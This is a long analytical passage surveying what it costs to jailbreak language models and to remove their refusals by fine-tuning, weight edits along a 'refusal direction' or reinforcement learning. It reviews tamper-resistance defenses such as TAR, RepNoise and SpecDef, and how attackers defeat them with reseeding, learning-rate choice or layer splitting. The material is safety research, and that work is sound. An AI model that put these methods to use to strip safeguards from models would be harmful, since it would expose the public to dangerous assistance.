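Developers also report hours. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters the company places around its models, includes "thousands of hours of red teaming". Such a total is hard to compare with the institute's figures because it combines many people's work. If 100 people each spend 30 hours on a model and all fail, the total is 3,000 hours, but the test shows only that none of them succeeded within 30. One person working for 3,000 hours could build on earlier failures and might get much further. A large group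 does bring more variety, though, and only one member needs the right idea. Developers who report hours should therefore also report how many people took part, how long each worked, and how long the first success took, if there was one.

### What the attacker gets for the money

A jailbreak that makes a model comply may also make its answers worse, for example because the request is written in an unusual encoding or placed inside an elaborate fiction that distracts the model from the problem. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax, after a 2025 paper of that name by Nikolić and others.

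Even a moderate jailbreak tax matters for long tasks. Suppose a model without safeguards gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95 percent of the time. It then gets the whole procedure right about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy per step to 85 percent, the model gets the whole procedure right only about 20 percent of the time. The attacker then needs about three times as many attempts to get a correct procedure, and may not be able to tell which attempt is correct. Setting the minimum capability κ in the definition of elicitation cost high enough would exclude such a jailbreak.

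Developers can't count on the tax, however. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhu and others, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. This may be because a stronger model can handle a strange prompt and still have enough ability left for the task. If Zhu and others are right, a $58 jailbreak becomes more valuable with each generation of models, even at the same price.

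The institute's results are similar. Its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards, and those for GPT-5.6 did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests. But these results are weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks than they seem, because the institute was looking for jailbreaks that preserve accuracy. In some of its comparisons, it keeps counting an expert's time until the expert finds one that does.

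FAR.AI's standard is lower. Its judges check whether an answer complies, stays on the subject and contains the expected harmful details, but not whether those details are correct. The lists of expected details came from another jailbroken model, which could be wrong, and the red-teamers who checked the judges had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. So the $58 and seven-hour figures may measure different things, besides being in different units. The $58 is the cost of finding a prompt that reliably gets detailed answers, while seven hours is the time needed to find one whose answers are also about as accurate as the model can make them.

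*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate jailbreaks separately on the capability they provide, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, much as security engineers already score software vulnerabilities. Under this scheme, two jailbreaks that took the same amount of money and expert time to find could receive very different ratings.

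## Cost of fine-tuning away refusals

An attacker who can train the model doesn't have to find a prompt that works. After one round of harmful fine-tuning, the model complies with most harmful requests, even when they are plainly worded. Researchers report how much fine-tuning this takes in training examples, gradient steps, tokens, GPU-hours (one graphics card running for one hour) or dollars, and these measures often give conflicting results.

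### Five ways to count

Some of the units are linked by arithmetic. If the attacker has n examples, goes through them e times and uses B of them in each step, then

steps = n × e / B.

Training a model with N weights on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, including the forward and backward passes. If an attacker trains a model with 8 billion weights on 100 examples of 200 tokens each, five times over, the run processes 100,000 tokens and takes 4,800 TFLOPs. At the text lengths used earlier, one step of the gradient search for jailbreak strings takes about 246 TFLOPs on a model of this size. The fine-tuning run therefore uses about as much compute as ten search steps on each of two requests, and it also works on all other requests.

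Each unit also leaves something out. An attacker can train on the same ten examples for five steps or five hundred, and each step can update every weight or only a small LoRA add-on. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, lists the steps and GPU-hours used by attacks in earlier studies. One full fine-tuning attack took 250 steps and 0.67 GPU-hours, while one LoRA attack took 2,500 steps but only 0.43 GPU-hours, though the two used different models of graphics card. Dollar figures also depend on the card's rental price, and only some include the work of preparing the examples.

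### The results of October 2023

Three papers from October 2023 showed that very little fine-tuning can remove refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, ten examples and five gradient steps raised the share from 0.3 to 50.0 percent, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the elicitation cost was at most ten examples for both models.

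Counting examples can leave out most of the training, because a model can train on the same examples many times. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged obedience, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 7.3 percent of the instructions after three passes over these examples, 49.1 percent after five, and 87.3 percent after ten.

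Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals, though it wasn't meant to. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models passed a threshold of 10 percent without training on any harmful examples, so their elicitation cost, counted in such examples, was zero. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it.

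In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models from five organizations to stop refusing, using 100 examples and one GPU-hour. Before training, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 questions from categories absent from the training examples. Afterwards, all eight gave them to at least 98 percent. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the rate was 93 percent after training on 50 examples and 99.5 percent after 100, which left almost no room for improvement in the largest run, with 2,000 examples. The model's average score on six general tests fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The training examples were all in English, but the model also answered 92.5 percent of the questions when they were asked in French. The GPU-hour does not include the work of preparing the examples, which Yang and colleagues generated with other language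 models and checked by hand.

The third paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), tested a large model. Retraining it took one graphics card and cost less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained one refused 5. The retrained model's scores on two general tests were about one percentage point higher. However, fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers.

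### How the cost has moved

By July 2024, the cost for a model of that size had fallen to less than $2.50. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU, and from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50. Newer methods reduced these times to about 30 minutes and one minute. The comparison with $200 is somewhat unfair because Volkov reused existing training examples. The smaller model also got worse at arithmetic problems, falling from 76 to 68 percent on a shortened test. But the training produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to pay for it.

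Volkov describes a longer trend, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This estimate is rough, because the 2022 figure is scaled up from the time another group needed to train a much smaller model, and the 2023 figure comes from private correspondence. The trend also compares models with similar test scores. An 8-billion-weight model from 2024 scores about as well as a 65-billion-weight model from early 2023, so the difference in size alone explains roughly an eightfold drop.

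In 2026, Feng, Wang and colleagues reported higher figures of 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours per attack on models with 3 to 8 billion weights, or $3 to $5.50 at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour. These figures don't show that the cost has risen, because the researchers trained on 4,000 requests for a fixed number of steps and weren't looking for the cheapest attack. One of their attacks also worked on a model with 14 billion weights, raising harmful answers on a standard test from 1 to 79 percent, and on a small reasoning model, raising them from 37 to 70 percent. The models belong to the Qwen2.5, Ministral and DeepSeek-R1 families, all of which have successors, so these results are little evidence of what it would cost to remove refusals from the newest open-weight models.

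The $0.20 figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is an even less reliable guide to the cost of attacking fine-tuning services today. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI before publishing it, and a provider can tighten its screening of uploaded data at any time, which may raise the cost. Nobody can screen the data used to fine-tune weights that are already public, so the measured cost of attacking them can only fall.

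### The first few tokens

One explanation for these low costs is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. The probability that a model writes a given harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token).

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, although the model would still continue it as before if something else supplied the first token. Fine-tuning only has to restore the first token's probability, and it automatically concentrates on that token because nearly all the training error is there. The error for a piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which here is about 9.2 for the first token and 0.1 for everything after it.

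Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found several signs that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its response with an apology and the beginning of a refusal. Most of the apparent safety can therefore come from the opening words. The probabilities that the two versions assign to each token of a harmful answer also differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less for later ones.

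In a fine-tuning attack using 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The error, the gradient and the change in the model's probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens. When the attack was repeated with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and restricted later tokens only weakly, the success rate reached 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. An attacker with the weights would leave the penalty out, but the result is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the start of the response.

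It is less clear that deeper training would make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the same model to return to a refusal even after its response had begun harmfully. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1 percent of the time and the new one 2.8 percent. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the new model, though its success rate was lower in several cases. A refusal that takes many supplied tokens to overcome can therefore still be removed in a few training steps.

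### Why training stops at the opening

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the pattern from the way training works. Let h_t be the harm expected from the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the part of the training gradient that comes from token t is the average of

Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(token t, given the earlier tokens) ),

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and ∇ log P shows how changing the weights would change the token's probability. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, h_t doesn't vary and the covariance is zero.

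Training penalizes the no-French model for every reply in French. If a reply that starts in French always continues in French, the penalty is certain after the first word. The second word doesn't affect the penalty, so the penalty doesn't train the model to continue differently. Young calls the point at which the harm is settled the harm horizon, and shows that the harm penalty provides no training signal for tokens beyond it. More data or longer training with the same objective wouldn't change this.

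Harm in real answers is rarely so clear-cut, since a response can begin helpfully and leave out the dangerous part. For these cases Young proves a weaker result, which limits the gradient at each token according to how much that token reduces uncertainty about harm. Measurements fit this version better than the strict one. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary preference training suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses with an average strength of 3.3 on the paper's scale, and reordering the training examples raised this to 9.0. The experiment tested the models on responses that already had a harmful beginning. Young's proof also concerns where in a response training acts. It doesn't predict how many fine-tuning steps an attacker needs or cover edits to a model's internal activity.

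### One direction in the activations

The other main explanation is based on such edits. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions and largely controls whether the model refuses. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing most of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga, which one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

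Editing the weights can make the same change permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs less than $5 of compute for a model with 70 billion weights. The edit uses no gradient steps and no harmful answers, only a set of harmful and harmless instructions. Showing that a model withstands 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether it withstands this attack.

The edited models mostly kept their abilities. On tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, nearly all scores stayed within the margin of error. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell consistently, including a drop of 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

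Erasing the direction worked better on some models than on others. The edited Qwen model with 72 billion weights gave harmful answers to 78 percent of a standard set of requests. The edited Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights did so for 4.4 percent when the researchers included the developer's default instructions and 62.9 percent when they omitted them. An attacker who has the weights can also omit the instructions, so the higher figure is the relevant one in that case.

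Later work finds that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often wrongly decline, including dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, lower than the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between safety refusals and refusals due to missing knowledge.

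This extra structure doesn't seem to protect models much. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any of the directions made models refuse more requests, harmful or not, and that the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests. The models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague, impossible or treated the model as a person, but an attacker has little reason to care about those. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind.

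A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still recognize them as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and others that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. They found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful. If so, the attacker removes the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it, which is presumably a smaller change than removing the recognition.

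The two explanations are compatible. Joad and colleagues measured the model's internal activity at the last token before the response, just before the model generates its first words. If a small part of that activity determines whether the model refuses, the effect on the output will appear in the first few tokens.

### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

The 2023 attacks all used supervised fine-tuning, which requires a harmful answer for every request. With reinforcement learning, the attacker needs only the requests and a program that scores how harmful the model's own answers are.

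Feng, Wang and colleagues compared both methods on three models with nearly equal computing time. They tried three learning rates for supervised training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table shows the share of harmful answers to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and the share of correct answers on a school mathematics test.

| Attack | Steps | GPU-hours | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
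| None | 0 | 0 | 5.8% | 89.4% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 500 | 1.50 | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| Supervised, medium learning rate | 500 | 1.50 | 65.5% | 33.2% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 500 | 1.50 | 68.1% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 1.67 | 78.6% | 89.2% |

The reinforcement-learning attacks took one-fifth as many steps as the supervised ones but slightly more GPU-hours. Each reinforcement-learning step takes more than five times as long because the model has to generate 128 answers before it can learn from them. Across the three models, the reinforcement-learning attacks took between 1.33 and 1.83 GPU-hours, and the supervised ones took between 1.00 and 1.83.

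The difference is larger if the attacker needs a capable model. Suppose the attacker requires at least 60 percent harmful answers and a score of at least 80 percent in mathematics. Reinforcement learning meets both conditions with 1.67 GPU-hours. None of the supervised runs meets both, so the cost of that attack is known only to exceed 1.50 GPU-hours. Feng, Wang and colleagues also rewrote a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge so that each question stated a harmful purpose. The original model, which often refused, got 15 percent right. The best supervised run got 52 percent, and reinforcement learning got 65 percent.

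The advantage may be smaller than the table suggests. With the low learning rate, supervised training of Ministral-8B reached 69 percent harmful answers and slightly raised the mathematics score, so an attacker who only wanted to keep the original ability would count it as a success. The advantage also depends on the test. On HarmBench, supervised training with the high learning rate and reinforcement learning were almost equal for Qwen2.5-7B, at 44 and 45 percent. Each supervised run also went through 4,000 examples twice, whereas Yang and colleagues needed 100 examples and did little damage. A supervised attacker who saved copies of the model during training might well find one that is both harmful and capable.

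Reinforcement learning requires the attacker to have a scoring program, which models can learn to exploit. Feng, Wang and colleagues saw models learn to write answers that scored high but that people judged to be harmless. On the other hand, the attacker doesn't need harmful answers to train on. This made no difference in their experiment, because the public dataset already contained answers, but it could matter a great deal in a specialized subject where the attacker doesn't know the right answers.

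### Starting from a model without refusals

An attacker could also take a pretrained model and teach it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. In their appendix, Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate what this takes from three published projects. The version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion weights took 500 GPU-hours and 940,000 examples, and the other two projects took 1,024 and 2,560 GPU-hours. They conclude that this approach takes about 270 to 1,400 times as much compute as fine-tuning away the refusals, which would explain why attackers prefer models that have already been through safety training.

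All three projects aimed for strong general-purpose models, so the gap is probably much smaller for an attacker who can accept a less polished assistant. Volkov cites 24 GPU-hours for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion weights. That is only about 13 times as many as Feng, Wang and colleagues needed for the attack that used the most compute. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and others that 1,000 examples are enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. This route still depends on someone else's pretraining, which by Volkov's estimate took about a million GPU-hours for a model with 65 billion weights.

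## Training meant to make refusals harder to remove

A few dollars of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so researchers have looked for training that makes them more expensive to remove. The developer has to apply this training before releasing the weights, because the attacker controls any further training after that. The defense is durable if refusals remain more expensive to remove even when the attacker spends more or changes the attack.

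### Blocking the attack or spoiling its result

Harmful fine-tuning succeeds only if the model becomes harmful and stays capable, so a defense can target either condition. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defenses and sorted them into two strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction lets the model learn them but is meant to make the same training ruin its other abilities. Suppose someone takes a model trained not to write French and retrains it on French text. With anchoring, the model would keep replying in English, while with self-destruction it might start to write French words but would lose its grammar in both languages.

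The fifteen defenses use four kinds of training objective, which Zloczower and colleagues call loss templates. All four include ordinary safety training and a term that keeps the model useful, but they differ in how they represent the attacker.

One type of defense trains the model to keep refusing when its weights or activations shift slightly in the most damaging direction. Vaccine shifts the activations, while VAA shifts the weights and emphasizes the examples on which the model currently does worst. The early steps of an attack change the weights only a little, so a model that tolerates small shifts should keep refusing through those steps.

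Another approach is to try to erase the information a model uses to produce harmful answers. Representation noising (RepNoise) attempts this by pushing the model's internal activity on harmful questions and answers toward random noise in every layer.

In the look-ahead template, the developer simulates an attack during training and penalizes its outcome:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

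Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_align for the ordinary objective, θ′ for the weights after a simulated harmful fine-tuning run, and λ for the importance of the penalty R. The strategy is anchoring if R is high when the attacked copy answers harmful requests, and self-destruction if R is high when the attacked copy still works well on harmless ones. The method that Henderson and colleagues tested on BERT fits this template.

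The last approach tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, without simulating an attack during training. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions, so that a training step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

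One method gets an effect like the first template's without any training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtract the model's weights before safety training from its weights after, find the few directions that account for most of the difference, and move the model further along them. They tested this on a version of Llama-2-7B that they had safety-trained themselves. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time with LoX and 63 percent without. After fine-tuning on obedience examples like those Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote, the rates were 42 and 84 percent. Both models got the same fine-tuning, so these figures don't measure how much more an attacker would need to bring the LoX model up to 63 or 84 percent.

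Increasing the amount of ordinary safety training also helped. Perin and colleagues safety-trained the same model on different amounts of preference data, then fine-tuned each version on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 33 percent for the version trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15 percent for the one trained on 65,600.

### Simulating the attacker: TAR

The best-known look-ahead defense is tampering attack resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests and then repeats the following cycle:

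1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and calculate the gradient of that preference. With several simulated attacks, average their gradients.
3. Calculate a second gradient, on harmless text, that keeps the original model's predictions accurate and its internal activity close to what it was.
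4. Update the original model with both gradients, discard the copy and start again.

The update in the last step is

new θ = θ − η (λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain),

where g_TR is the gradient from the attacked copies, g_retain the gradient from the harmless text, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Strictly, g_TR should reflect how a change in the original weights would alter all 64 steps of the attack. That is very expensive to compute, so TAR treats the shift from the original weights to the attacked ones as fixed and applies the attacked copy's gradient directly to the original.

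Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version that suppresses hazardous knowledge instead of training refusals. When they used a penalty that maximized the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it quickly fell again. Rewarding the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token worked better, and eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

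The results were more striking for the knowledge version of TAR. Without a defense, Llama-3-8B answered 70.5 percent of a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology correctly. With TAR, it scored 35.2 percent after an attack, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. With the best competing method it scored 61.3 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. It was less reliable against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't covered.

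The gain for refusals was small. The jailbreak success rate after fine-tuning, averaged over five attacks, was 63.9 percent with TAR and 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. (The TAR figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7.) If a success rate of 50 percent counts as breaking a model, the attacks on average broke both. Quoting the biology results would therefore overstate TAR's effect on refusals. TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

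### Changing the attack slightly

Both TAR and RepNoise did much worse when other researchers repeated the tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first tested the claim that a RepNoise model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Using the published model, code, data and settings, they reproduced the result. They then shuffled the training examples randomly and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates in the original study, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the same attack made ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat.

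TAR's biology version also failed under some random seeds in reruns of three of the original attacks. One defense or the other also failed when Qi, Wei and colleagues changed the implementation of the training procedure, the learning-rate schedule, the dataset, or the prompt format used in the test. They didn't test TAR's refusal version, because its developers had reported only a marginal benefit.

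An attacker can easily exploit this kind of luck. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker needs five runs on average, so the defense makes the attack take at most five times as much compute as one that always works. That is a real increase, but a run of 1,000 steps on a model of this size isn't expensive. An average over seeds hides the problem because the attacker keeps only the best run.

Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend narrower claims, similar to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, whereas a later version, which cites their study, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

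Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, found a different weakness in TAR. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps on hazardous biology, tested each one every 100 steps, and computed the area under

safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the error rate on hazardous questions after t steps and capability is the average score on three general tests. The TAR model came last with 0.145, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. (The text gives TAR 0.161, which is still the lowest score.) Its average error rate on hazardous questions was 92 percent. Guessing would give about 75, so the model presumably often failed to produce any usable answer. Its average capability was only 14 percent.

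The collapse counts against TAR if the published model was already this weak, because few people would want to use it. If the attack caused the collapse, the attacker ended up with a useless model, which is the purpose of a self-destruction defense, and a score that multiplies safety by capability penalizes TAR unfairly. The area combines the two cases.

Resistance to fine-tuning also does not protect a model from other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) broke models defended with TAR or SEAM. Their methods need little compute and no fine-tuning, and had success rates between 16 and 96 percent.

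### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They argue that each type of defense protects the model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack, and that enough further training will move the model out of the protected region. To test this, they applied six defenses to each of four open-weight models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β) and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, which took 3,375 steps. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA, SDD, two look-ahead methods called Booster and CTRAP, and a method borrowed from unlearning.

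In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count of runs. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

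A defense could still be worthwhile if it greatly delayed that outcome, but most of the delays can't have been long. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, which took 1,125 steps, and over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The attack also didn't always damage the model's general performance. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general tests rose from 45.1 to 53.7 percent.

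The exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. Before the attack, this model answered 42.5 percent of the general questions correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for undefended Zephyr. After the attack at the highest learning rate, it answered 37.8 percent correctly. A developer might accept such a loss in a narrow product but probably not in a general assistant. On Llama-3.1, VAA was one of the six defenses that ended level with the undefended model.

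The experiment used one random seed per run, one harmful dataset and one training objective. Given the results of Qi, Wei and colleagues, the single seed matters most for the exception, VAA on Zephyr, which might have failed with another seed. A more inventive attacker could also have done better against the other defenses, so the failures are more certain than the success. However, Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models themselves and had to adapt the unlearning method to a new purpose, so the original developers might have produced stronger versions. The six defenses also didn't include TAR, RepNoise or any other method designed to erase harmful information.

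### Slowing the attacker down

Some defenses may work by slowing gradient descent, whatever else they were designed to do. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyze how far this approach can go in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their theory concerns curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

Imagine a model with only two weights. Moving the first changes the error sharply (curvature 10,000), and moving the second changes it gently (curvature 1). In the simplest form of gradient descent, each step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by

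1 − η × curvature,

where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2/10,000, the first weight overshoots further at every step and the training diverges. The attacker must therefore use a tiny learning rate, say 0.0001. At that rate, the second weight gets only 0.01 percent closer per step and needs about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance. If the largest curvature were 10, the attacker could set η to 0.1 and cover half the distance in about seven steps.

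A developer who raises the largest curvature thus forces every attacker using ordinary training methods to use a lower learning rate. Below a certain rate, around 10⁻⁶ for many language models, the updates are too small to have any effect.

Earlier defenses don't raise the curvature nearly enough for that. Rosati and colleagues retrained defended models on hazardous biology at several learning rates and counted the steps each model needed to answer 60 percent of a test correctly. The table shows averages over three runs, which stopped after about 510 steps.

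| Model | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would report a censored result of more than 510 steps for both defenses. An attacker who can choose the rate needs about 30 steps for RepNoise and 66 for TAR. Without a defense, the minimum is 10 steps, so RepNoise multiplies the number of steps by about three and TAR by between six and seven. These multipliers probably overstate the defenses' effect slightly, because the undefended model started at 48 percent on the test and the defended ones at 33 and 29, so the defended models had more to recover. TAR recovered its knowledge here, while the TAR model that Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked at a similar learning rate became useless. The two studies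 used different training setups, and the discrepancy may be another instance of the sensitivity that Qi, Wei and colleagues describe.

Rosati and colleagues designed SpecDef to see what a defense based purely on curvature could achieve. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α. These values are the factors by which a layer stretches its input in its main directions. An extra layer next to each modified one reverses the added stretching, so the model's answers hardly change. Scores on general tests stayed within about one point of the original even when α was a billion.

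Without SpecDef, harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3.1-8B to a harmfulness score of 60 percent in 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef and α set to a million, every run at every learning rate destroyed the model within about ten steps. But a small α can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, α = 1,000 reduced the average length of the attack from 293 steps to 33. At least one of the three runs ended in collapse, but the average harmfulness score was 67 percent. The larger gradients apparently sped up learning without always destroying the model.

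Raising the learning rate doesn't help against SpecDef, but changing the model's structure does. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can replace one heavily stretched layer with several mildly stretched ones. If M is the largest singular value, splitting each layer into k layers reduces it to

M^(1/k).

For example, a factor of a million becomes three factors of a hundred. In a test with one defended layer and α at a million, adding two layers was enough, and the model relearned hazardous biology in about 100 steps. The attacker needs more compute when every layer is defended. A model with 360 million weights had to be made about four times as large when α was 100,000 and ten times as large when α was 10 million. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The developer can raise α a hundredfold without penalty, but this makes the attacker's model only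 two and a half times as large.

Someone who recognizes the defense may need even less effort to get past it, because they can merge the extra layers back into their neighbors, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend the approach only for preventing accidents, such as a customer unintentionally removing refusals. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a drawback even for that use. The proof covers only defenses that work by raising curvature, so it doesn't rule out a lasting defense of another kind.

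### Does earlier safety training last longer?

These defenses all modify a model that has finished pretraining. Perhaps safety would last longer if the model learned it during pretraining, since later fine-tuning would then have more to undo.

One version of this idea is to shape how a model expects AI systems to behave. Tice and others trained models on synthetic documents about AI, either during pretraining or in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in multiple-choice questions, and documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that the models trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose the aligned action about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the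 others. These percentages don't measure how many harmful fine-tuning steps it would take to change the models' choices.

OpenAI repeated the midtraining on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems choose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which they choose the misaligned action, and gave a third no midtraining. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

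On questions close to the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order, though by less than Tice and others had found. In more realistic conversations, the two midtrained models behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one test, the model that had read about misaligned AI did better than the one that had read about aligned AI. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI did not try harmful fine-tuning, and the only later training was the reasoning stage, whose length it doesn't report. But if a disposition fades during training unrelated to safety, harmful fine-tuning would presumably remove it easily. OpenAI suggests that more data, other kinds of documents or an earlier start might work better.

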